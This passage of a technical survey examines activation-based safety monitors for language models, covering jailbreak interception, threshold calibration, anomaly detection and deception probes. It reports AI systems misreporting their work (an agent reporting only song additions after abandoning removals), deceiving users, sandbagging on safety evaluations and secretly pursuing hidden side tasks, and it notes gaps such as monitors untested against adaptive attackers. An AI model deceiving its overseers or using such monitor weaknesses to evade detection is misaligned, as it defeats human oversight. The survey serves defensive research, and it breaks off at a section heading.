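At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often looked benign on this measure. As the model answered, the average score moved into the malicious region and stayed there. This happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Most kinds of attack triggered an interception within about 18 to 33 tokens, though attacks that wrap the request in nested fiction took about 86.

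This is good evidence for monitoring the answer as well as the prompt, but weaker evidence for time series features. The answers to successful jailbreaks contain harmful instructions, so we would expect the activations to look more malicious once the model starts writing those instructions. A probe that reads only the current token might detect the same change, and the paper doesn't compare its smoothed score with such a probe.

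Some smoothing seems useful. On Vicuna-7B, pausing at the first token over the threshold added 8.9 percentage points of false positives. Waiting for three such tokens in a row reduced this to 1.5 points, and waiting for five reduced it to 0.8, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 5% and then 10%. These figures include the judge, so they reflect the trade-off for the whole system.

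*PGuard* (2026) reports that its moving-average scores stayed above the threshold for at least 50 tokens in a row in about 93% of flagged samples, compared with 60% to 69% for scores without memory. A moving average changes slowly by design, so part of that difference would appear whatever the text contained. The figures for scores without memory are therefore better evidence that harmful content lasts.

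### TrajGuard's results

The researchers tested 12 kinds of attack, including optimized strings of characters, role-play, ciphers and translation, with 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the top score. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the 12 kinds.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
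|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard cut the attack success rate from about 65% to 5% on average, so it stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The paper reports an average defence rate of 95% because it also counts the 25% to 48% of attacks that failed without any defence.

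Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are language models trained to classify harmful text, and in this test they read only the prompts. TrajGuard's judge also read the start of the answer. This is a large advantage against attacks such as ciphers, where the prompt looks like gibberish but the answer may not. A fair comparison would let the two guard models read the partial answers too. Even with prompts alone, Qwen3Guard did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B.

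TrajGuard's low false positive rate depends on both of its stages, the activation monitor and the judge. Together they added no refusals on 200 ordinary instructions. On 250 harmless questions that sound sensitive, they raised Vicuna-7B's refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points from 37%. Without the judge, the monitor added 18.4 points over both sets. The researchers set the monitor's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign text. If that means 0.5% of benign tokens exceed the threshold, and if token scores were independent, 47% of 128-token answers, the maximum length in this test, would trigger a false alarm. Smoothing makes the scores strongly correlated, which would lower that figure, but the test questions were probably harder than the text used to set the threshold, which would raise it.

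The judge alone, called every 40 tokens, had the same false positive rate as the full system but added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. The activation monitor therefore saves computation. Its contribution to detection is unknown, because the paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded with either stage alone. One result suggests that the judge was often the weaker part. When the researchers replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on ciphers and nested fiction, attack success rates fell from 10–19% to 4–10% for ciphers and from 6–19% to 0–6% for nested fiction. The activation monitor hadn't changed, so it must have paused many answers that the original judge then let through.

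The four main models date from 2023 and 2024. An appendix adds a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and gives an average attack success rate of 0.05%, which should be 5%. The appendix's table lists 0.05 in the same format as the main results, and with 100 requests per attack, the smallest possible nonzero rate for one kind of attack is 1%. So TrajGuard did about as well on Qwen3-32B as on the older models. The researchers didn't test attackers who know about the monitor and try to keep the activations in the benign region.

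### Choosing a threshold

A false positive rate measured on a few hundred short answers may not hold in use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study how to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold, and they count false alarms per sequence rather than per step. Suppose the monitor would flag F of n safe calibration sequences at some threshold. One of their methods, conformal risk control, accepts the threshold only if

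(F + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false positive rate. For ε = 1%, 99 safe sequences allow no false alarms at all, and 999 allow nine.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too lenient. Gao instead requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below ε. The smallest number of independent safe units for which this is possible is

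n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε)

That is 59 units for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Extra tokens from the same conversation don't count towards these numbers.

The false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per task. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in the tool results it reads. The agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao counted a task as a false alarm if a probe flagged any of its safe attempts. If all ten attempts were safe and independent, a 5% false alarm rate per attempt would become about 40% per task.

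One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms per task, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which an attack succeeded. Another probe, with a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, flagged 14 of 75 safe tasks, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.17%. The 10% guarantee failed because the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks, and more calibration data of the same kind would not have fixed that.

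A single threshold also doesn't account for position in the text. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a separate threshold for each step. The limitation matters for activations because their statistics change over the course of a text even when nothing is wrong.

### Measuring the delay

Schirmer and colleagues compared their fixed threshold with a sequential test called the e-valuator. At each step, the test estimates how much more likely the scores so far are for an unsafe sequence than for a safe one:

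M(t) = p(s(1), ..., s(t) | unsafe) / p(s(1), ..., s(t) | safe)

The test raises an alarm when M(t) reaches 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. For safe sequences, the expected value of M(t) is 1 at every step, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound holds for sequences of any length and doesn't require independent scores, so it would solve the accumulation problem if the two probabilities were known. In practice they have to be estimated, and one version of the test exceeded its limit on Mistral-7B's mathematics solutions.

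On mathematics problems, the sequential tests detected more wrong solutions, but the fixed threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution on average. The scores came from separate verifier models. Delay was measured as the alarm's position divided by the sequence length, averaged over the cases caught, so a monitor can look fast because it misses the difficult cases. It was also measured from the start of the sequence rather than from the error, so an immediate alarm on a late error counts as slow.

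Measuring from the start of the harm requires knowing where it starts, but most safety datasets label only whole answers. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) estimates the starting point during training. It first labels every token of a harmful answer as harmful, then gradually shifts the labels towards the places where the detector's score rose in the previous round. This avoids manual labelling, but a detector that reacts late at first could learn to keep reacting late.

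Zibakhsh and colleagues had better data for measuring delay, with the first unsafe sentence marked in 813 unsafe answers. They compared their own method with a probe on the activations of Qwen3-0.6B and with a separate guard model of the same size. Their method runs a lightly modified copy of Qwen3-0.6B's upper layers alongside the originals. They set the thresholds on 1,703 safe answers and calculated false positive rates per answer.

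| Monitor | Caught at 5% | Median delay at 5% | Caught at 1% | Median delay at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| Modified copy | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
| Separate guard model | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |

The probe added 1.6% to the time per token, compared with 86% for the separate guard model. *SentGuard* (2026) reduces the number of decisions by checking once per sentence. It caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences, but flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

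In Zibakhsh and colleagues' test, lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% added between 3 and 10 tokens to the median delay, which is shorter than a typical sentence. It also made each monitor miss about another 24% of the unsafe answers. The main drawback of strict thresholds is therefore that more unsafe answers never trigger an alarm.

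## Detecting distribution shift without labelled anomalies

The monitors in the last section learned from examples of what they were meant to catch. Even TrajGuard needs malicious instructions to define one of its two regions. An anomaly detector needs only normal activations, so it can also flag a failure that nobody has examples of, such as a new kind of attack or an unwanted behaviour that a model learned in training.

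### Fit, score, set a threshold

To build such a detector, one records activations on a reference set of normal texts and fits a description to them, such as their mean and covariance. The detector scores each new text by its distance from that description, often the Mahalanobis distance, as in TrajGuard. One sets the threshold on other normal texts, as in the last section.

Setting the threshold requires normal texts that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance. Suppose the reference set has 200 normal texts, each described by 64 normally distributed numbers. The squared Mahalanobis distance of these texts from their own mean averages 63.7. For new normal texts it averages 95.5, because the estimated covariance partly fits chance variation in the original 200. A threshold that flags 1% of the reference texts would therefore flag roughly 65% of new normal ones. If there are more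 dimensions than texts, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, would therefore need thousands of reference texts, or its dimensions would have to be reduced first.

Noticing that the traffic has changed is much easier than stopping one bad answer, because averaging over many texts can reveal a shift too small to see in any one of them. If a new group of users shifts the average value of a feature by 0.2 standard deviations, no single text will look odd, but the average over 1,000 independent texts will be about 6.3 standard errors from its usual value.

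### One row of features per text

This kind of detector can score each token or each text as a whole. Computing the distance at every token gives a score series for the pooling and alarm rules already described. To score a whole text, the detector summarises the text's score series as a row of features and measures how far that row lies from the rows of normal texts.

People who run large groups of servers already use the second approach. A package described on RDocumentation computes features such as lag correlation and spectral entropy for each server's measurements, reduces them to two principal components and looks for outliers there. *Outlier Detection in Data Streams* applies a similar method to series that are still arriving. Its manual on the R Project site lists features such as level shift, spikiness and burstiness, all of which would make sense for a probe score.

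A joint distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, can catch unusual combinations of features even when each feature is within its normal range. Suppose that in normal texts, a probe's mean score and its longest run of high scores have a correlation of 0.8. One new text is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features. A second has the same high mean, but its longest run is 1.5 standard deviations below average. Separate limits on each feature would treat the two texts alike, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 for the first and 4.7 for the second. If the features are normally distributed, only 1% of normal texts have a distance above 3.0.

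Extra features can make an anomaly harder to detect, though. Suppose a text departs from normal by four standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in the rest, which adds 16 to its squared distance. With p independent features, the squared distance of normal texts has a standard deviation of √(2p), so the departure amounts to 2.4 standard deviations with 22 features, but only 0.4 with the 783 in tsfresh. Without labels to show which features are useless and can be dropped, someone has to decide in advance which kinds of departure matter.

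### Alice and Bob

Mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies the same approach to a model's internal processing. It aims to flag cases where a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks fine. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wide range of these detectors for the research group EleutherAI.

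They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on sets of simple questions, such as whether a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. The detectors had a reference set of Alice's cases and had to flag Bob's.

EleutherAI reports that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of this test. But it could have succeeded just by detecting the name, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The reference set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Even the normal test cases therefore differ from the reference set, and a good detector has to ignore that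 difference.

In EleutherAI's plots of layer 16 for the city questions, one principal component separated Alice's cases from Bob's, and the next separated the easy reference questions from the hard test questions. This makes detection hard, because a plain distance from the reference set includes both differences.

The detectors differ in what they read from the model and in how they score it. Some read activations. Others read attributions, which estimate how much the answer would change if one replaced the output of an attention head with its average. "Probe shift" applies the same replacement to a probe that predicts the model's answer. As for scoring, the local outlier factor compares how crowded the reference data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. These are average AUROCs over the question sets:

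| Reading | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy has an advantage over the other rules because it uses the whole unlabelled test set. It rescales the data so that the reference set varies equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction where the test set varies most. This works well when the anomalies resemble each other, as Bob's do. EleutherAI points out that it might not help if every anomaly were of a new kind. It also can't catch the first anomaly as it happens, since it needs a collection of them.

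The detectors' performance varied widely by task and model. On arithmetic, they averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 with both models. On the city questions, they averaged 0.909 with Mistral but 0.494 with Llama, which is chance level, although Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on this task. On judging the sentiment of a text, they were near chance with both models. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

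The choice of scoring rule made little difference. Across question sets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both used Mistral's activations. Performance depended on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations already were. Switching from Mistral's activations to its attributions helped more in one case, raising the local outlier factor's AUROC from 0.513 to 0.957 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

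Most of the detectors did at least as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ. For example, the Mahalanobis distance with Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 where the answers match and 0.790 where they differ. The detectors therefore respond to the unusual context or way of working, whether or not it leads to a mistake.

Nearly all of these detectors compare one reading per question and layer with the reference readings. The questions are short and have yes-or-no answers, so there is hardly any time series to analyse, and the experiments can't show whether using drift or timing would improve detection.

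### EigenTrack

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, do follow the activations as a series. Their method has five steps:

1. At each token, it joins the activations of several layers into one long vector.
2. It stacks the vectors of the last N tokens into a matrix H(t) with N rows.
3. It computes the singular values σ_i of H(t) and from them the eigenvalues λ_i = σ_i²/N. Each eigenvalue measures how large the activations in the window are along one direction.
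4. It reduces the eigenvalues to 22 features per window, including the largest ones, the gaps between them and the spectral entropy.
5. A recurrent network, usually a GRU, reads the features window by window and outputs a score.

The spectral entropy measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread:

S = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

If a window has eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.71 and the gap λ₁/λ₂ is 8. If all four eigenvalues are 2.5, the entropy rises to its maximum of 1.39 and the gap falls to 1. Other features measure the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues that pure noise would produce. Ettori and colleagues expect activations to move towards this noise pattern when a model hallucinates or meets unfamiliar input.

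Shuffling the tokens inside a window does not change the eigenvalues, so EigenTrack uses order only between windows. The formula also does not subtract the average activation. All tokens in a text share this constant offset, so the largest eigenvalue probably reflects it as much as any change in activations across tokens.

EigenTrack needs labels because its recurrent network trains on both familiar text and the kind of unfamiliar text it has to detect, while the baselines use no unfamiliar examples. The test used questions from the WebQuestions dataset as familiar text and Eurlex, a legal dataset, as unfamiliar text. With Llama models of 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, EigenTrack reached AUROCs of 0.855, 0.892 and 0.924, beating the best baseline by 0.023, 0.015 and 0.003. With the largest model, a simple cosine distance scored 0.920, so neither the labels nor the recurrent network added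 much.

For hallucination, the AUROC with the largest Llama model was 0.894, compared with 0.871 for the best alternative. But the labelling was unusual. The model answered either a passage's own question or an unrelated question written by another model, and answers to unrelated questions counted as hallucinations after a check by a language model. The detector could therefore score well by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage. The results for short answers fit this explanation, since the AUROC rose steeply within the first few generated tokens and then levelled off. Ettori and colleagues, however, interpret the rise as early warning of an error.

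They also found that shorter windows gave a higher AUROC but took more computation, and they recommend 25 to 50 tokens. They did not test the same features without their order, for example by averaging them over all windows. Fitting a mean and covariance to windows of normal text would be an easy way to use the 22 features without labels, but they don't report that either.

### Typos look anomalous too

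Most unusual texts are harmless. Typing errors are a good test of a detector because they change the text without changing what the user wants. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors.

Researchers replaced single letters in 100 prompts with letters from neighbouring keys and compared the activations of three models before and after. At the token with the typo, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its length hardly changed. A vector that turns by an angle θ without changing length moves by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so the typo moved the activation by about 73% to 94% of its length. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

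The change in angle fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end of the prompt turned the final activation by only 4.7°, while replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4°. A language model compared 594 pairs of responses and judged that the model being tested had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of them.

David and colleagues tested how small typing errors affect a supervised probe that detects malicious prompts from Llama's activation at the last token of the user's message. With about three errors per message, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. They didn't test an anomaly detector. One fitted on clean text would probably make the opposite mistake and flag harmless messages with typos, because it flags any large change in the activations.

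Pooling scores over the whole message solved the problem when the errors were near its end, and the probes that did this lost at most 0.5 points of recall. When every second word had a typo, probes with attention-weighted or maximum pooling lost about 4 points, and a small neural network with average pooling lost 17. Another remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at its end, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. This cut the loss from the original mix of errors to 0.6 points.

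An isolated typo disturbs the series for up to about ten tokens, so a detector that raises an alarm only after a longer disturbance should ignore it. This rule wouldn't help with a message full of typos, where the disturbance continues throughout. Including messy text in the reference set is better protection, because the fitted covariance then allows for it.

Other ordinary changes, such as a switch to a new dataset, can lower performance more. David and colleagues also trained their probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out. Even without typos, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe.

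### Lessons from sensor data

Engineers have looked for anomalies in sensor data for decades, but for much of that time they measured progress on poor benchmarks. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) showed that a single line of code could solve 316 of the 367 series in a popular collection from Yahoo. Flagging every jump larger than some constant was enough for 193 of them. Wu and Keogh picked the constant for each series using the labels, so the line isn't a usable detector, but it shows how easy the problems were.

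They found three other flaws. In some test series, more than half of the points were anomalies. In others, the anomalies came mostly near the end, so a detector could do well by always choosing the last point. Many labels were also wrong or incomplete. A well-known series of taxi rides in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that were just as unusual, including Independence Day and a street protest, but a detector that found only those would have scored zero.

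*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a cleaner benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Each series starts with a normal stretch for training, so detectors can learn from normal data alone (*PaAno+*, 2026). Simple methods did well on the benchmark. The best of 40 algorithms on single-channel series was a form of principal component analysis applied to short windows, and an ordinary convolutional network came first on series with several channels.

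Liu and Paparrizos also criticise a scoring rule called point adjustment, which treats a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it. Suppose a detector flags 1% of points at random. The probability that it flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch of 321 points, the average length in TSB-AD's test series, is 1 − 0.99^321, or 96%. If 4.5% of points are anomalous, as in those series, the detector's F1 score after adjustment is about 0.88. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* likewise found that random scores could match the best published methods under this rule.

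The current leader on TSB-AD is also simple. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly edit a short program and test it on artificial anomalies. The resulting detector for single series computes the power spectrum of a short window and reduces it to 19 numbers, such as the spectrum's entropy and the balance between slow and fast waves. It fits a mean and covariance to these numbers over the normal stretch, scores new windows by their Mahalanobis distance from that mean, and combines the scores from several window lengths.

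Berghaus also kept this scoring method and replaced the 19 numbers with catch22. These are average scores on TSB-AD's single series, using the error-tolerant kind of precision-recall area described earlier:

| Detector | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Berghaus's spectral detector | 53.9 |
| Earlier Fourier detector | 35.0 |
| catch22, distance to the most similar window | 32.0 |
| catch22, Mahalanobis distance | 28.4 |

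The choice of features thus mattered more than the distance measure. Catch22 had also done worst among the feature lists that Attia El Hili and colleagues compared, so a set chosen for classification may be a poor choice for anomaly detection. On a second benchmark, the old clustering method k-means did better than the spectral detector on single series by the measures that emphasise precision.

### What carries over to activations

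The lessons about testing also apply to activations because they don't depend on where a series comes from. Anyone who proposes a detector for activations should first try a one-line alternative, such as the text's length or its average distance from normal. EigenTrack's test with legal texts might fail this check, since a count of legal terms could separate them from ordinary web questions. The unit of scoring matters just as much, because counting detections per session but false alarms per token inflates a detector's score, as point adjustment does.

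Wu and Keogh also ask researchers to state which changes a detector should ignore. For activations, the list would include typos, text length, position in the text and the user's language. None of the detectors above comes with such a list, although Johnston and colleagues included two harmless changes in their test, new names and harder questions.

In both fields, a detector that works on one dataset may fail on another. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos observe this in *TSB-AutoAD*, and the results for Alice and Bob match. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* reports that even for sensor data, it remains unclear which methods are best because so many evaluations were flawed.

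It is unclear whether short spectral detectors would also lead on activations. Many sensor series have a regular rhythm, such as a heartbeat or a machine cycle, that an anomaly disrupts, but a probe's score has no obvious rhythm. Berghaus's detector came last of ten methods on the precision-recall score for TSB-AD's stock-market series, which are also unlikely to have a regular cycle. TSB-AD's single-variable series are also long, averaging about 52,000 steps, and many of a language model's answers are shorter than the average anomaly in those series.

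## Deception and reward hacking across tokens

Detecting deception without labelled examples requires guessing in advance how a lie affects a score series. Three guesses are plausible. The score could jump only at the tokens of the false statement. It could stay slightly high throughout because the model is playing a dishonest role. Or it could be high at the end of the prompt or during the reasoning, when the model decides to lie, and normal once the answer begins.

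### What each pattern would look like

In a hypothetical 200-token answer, 10 consecutive tokens make a false claim, and honest tokens score 0. A brief event raises the scores of those 10 tokens to 1, a sustained state raises all 200 to 0.3, and an early decision raises only the last token of the prompt to 1.

| Pattern | Mean of the answer | Highest 10-token average | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
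| Brief event | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Sustained state | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Early decision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The position of the peak and the longest run of high scores would also help detect a brief event. A sustained state keeps the score roughly level, so trend, volatility and timing features would miss it, and rescaling each series, as catch22 normally does, would remove the difference in level. A CUSUM could detect it by adding up the small excesses across tokens. If a shift toward deception or reward hacking happens during the reasoning, the change in score from one third of the reasoning to the next might show it.

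Lies of omission are harder to locate at specific tokens. In one AgentDecept run, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 update a Spotify playlist. The model added the requested songs, gave up on removing others after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and then reported only the additions. No token in such a report has to be false, so there may be no event to detect.

### When a model settles on a lie

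Some evidence supports both an early decision and a brief event. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. At the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer, they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word predictions and found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Switching off MLP parts at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Truthful answers did not depend on these tokens in the same way.

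In longer answers, a score based on the difference between lying and honest activations was higher at the tokens that made up the lie. But the prompt had told the model to lie, so the model could prepare the lie before answering. A model that lies because honesty has become inconvenient might decide to lie only after it has started answering.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied lies that nobody had asked for. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deception pays, such as selling a used car with known defects. To find out when a model became committed to deceiving, they cut its reasoning after sentence k, had the model continue from there 50 times, and computed

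p(k) = (continuations that end in deception) / 50

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k−1)

They counted a sentence as a commitment point if Δ(k) was above 0.3. When p is near 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.1, so the threshold is about three standard errors.

The deception rate often stayed flat for many sentences and then jumped. The first jump came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. Only 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive traces contained a jump, and no model's share exceeded 58%. The other traces may have started with a high deception rate or climbed in smaller steps. Some of the labels are also rough. In a maze game, any advice that didn't follow a shortest path counted as deceptive, including honest mistakes.

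*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that how early a probe can detect a model's final answer depends on how hard the question is. The researchers trained probes to predict which multiple-choice option a reasoning model would finally pick. On easier recall questions, the probes could often identify the answer from the start, while the model went on writing as if it were still deciding. On hard science questions, the probes' accuracy rose gradually. Goodfire calls the behaviour on easier questions "performative" but doesn't consider it deceptive. When a deception monitor's score rises may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task.

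The same study offers unusually strong evidence for using more than one token. Probes that used attention to pool activations from the text so far averaged 88% accuracy across all positions in the reasoning. Linear probes on a single token reached at most 32%, and chance was 25%. The model's own attention could have copied the answer into every later activation, but if it did, a linear probe couldn't read it there. The pooled probes don't measure trends or volatility, so the result supports using earlier tokens more than it supports tracking how activations change across them.

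### Apollo's probes assume a sustained state

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The researchers presented simple facts as Llama-3.3-70B's own responses, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses this design and explains that the training text stops before the end of each fact. The words are therefore the same in both conditions and could still lead to a true or a false statement, so only the model's apparent intention should differ.

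The probe scores every token of a response and averages the scores. Apollo tested it on scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests. Apollo found that its best probes did about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcripts.

The training design treats deception as a sustained state, labelling every token after the deceptive instruction as deceptive although none of the words is false. A probe trained this way should respond to a deceptive setting as well as to a lie, and there are signs that it does. Apollo Research reports that the probe fires on honest confessions of earlier deception. It fires far less on everyday answers unrelated to deception, so it may partly detect text about deception. If so, a threshold set on everyday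 chat would flag too many honest answers in conversations where lying is a theme.

Averaging also caused errors in some of Apollo's examples, where the scores of individual tokens looked reasonable but their mean led to the wrong classification. This could happen when a long, otherwise honest answer contains a short lie. A rolling maximum might do better in that case, but it would also make the probe more sensitive to single passages about deception.

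Apollo also tried adding the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the response, with "No" as the model's answer. A probe on the activations after this exchange separated deceptive responses from unrelated ones almost perfectly. The question makes the earlier deception detectable at the current token, so the monitor doesn't need to find where in the series the lie occurred.

### Which tokens to average

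To find what matters most in building this kind of probe, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, training facts, layers and choices of tokens, then measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
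| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The five options in the last row were the first 5 tokens of the response, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and only the formatting tokens. Natarajan and colleagues averaged over the chosen tokens in each case and never tested a maximum, a trend or any other feature of the series' shape, so the row doesn't show that timing is unimportant. The percentages also depend on how different the options were. The instructions described many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, while several of the token choices overlapped heavily.

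The choice of tokens mattered so little that the difference between an honest and a deceptive instruction seems to be present across the whole response, which is consistent with a sustained state. However, the researchers compared the probes on three datasets in which the prompt sets up the lie before the answer begins. The result could be different for a model that starts honestly and lies in its last sentence.

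The choice of instruction pair matters because deception takes many forms. With Apollo's standard pair, the average AUROC on ten datasets was 0.689 for Gemma. On one dataset, where prompts pressure the model to contradict a fact it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. An instruction pair about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. In another example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies did not.

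*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found even larger reversals with probes that average over the response. One logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about matters such as being human, but 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something hazardous. The probe's score therefore tends to be higher for lies than for honest answers in the first case, and lower in the second. A feature such as "rises late in the answer" would have the same problem, because a rise could indicate deception in one setting and honesty in another.

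A single series of probe scores may also miss some lies. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model. Using several probes would cover more of these directions but would also raise more false alarms. Models optimized against a monitor may also learn to evade it.

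### One false claim in a long agent run

AgentDecept shows that adding probes can have serious drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. This scoring suits brief events, since a false claim may be a single sentence in a long run. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false positive rate per neutral turn.

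The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes crosses its threshold. The wider definition of deception added only two deceptive runs, but at a 2% false-alarm rate the number caught fell from 21 of 37 to 14 of 39. More probes produce more false alarms, so each threshold has to be stricter to keep the rate at 2%. The experiment had so few concealment cases that it provides almost no evidence about whether omissions leave a detectable trace.

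A maximum also discards everything before the claim, which may matter. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after a notice from an apparent authority at the start. When they moved the notice to turn 2, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. An early notice may shape the agent's plan before it starts work. But the researchers had picked these tasks because the model deceived the user the first time, so some of the drop would probably have appeared even with the notice still at the start.

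In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) applied the follow-up question to agents secretly working on a second task. After every tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes", which gives a time series with one value per step. Once the agent has done something unrequested, "No" is false at every later step, so even a brief event has a lasting effect on which answer is true. In one plotted run, the score crosses its threshold at the step where the secret task begins.

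The probes trained on 152,980 transcripts, more than earlier deception probes used. At a 1% false positive rate per step on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a language model reading Qwen's actions did. Because the rate is per step, false alarms add up over a run. On one benchmark with long runs, general questions produced too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

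They also compared probes that read one token with probes that read the whole follow-up exchange. On the larger models, the AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the two multi-token probes reached 0.98 and the single-token ones reached 0.89 and 0.94. One multi-token probe is a small transformer that can use token order, while the other uses only the mean and covariance of the activations, which don't depend on that order. Since these two did equally well, the gain seems to come from reading more tokens rather than from their order.

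In another test, two fine-tuned models each denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. AgentDecept's method of replaying a transcript through a different model couldn't detect such a lie, because the difference is in the weights of the model that wrote the transcript.

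### Reward hacking during reasoning

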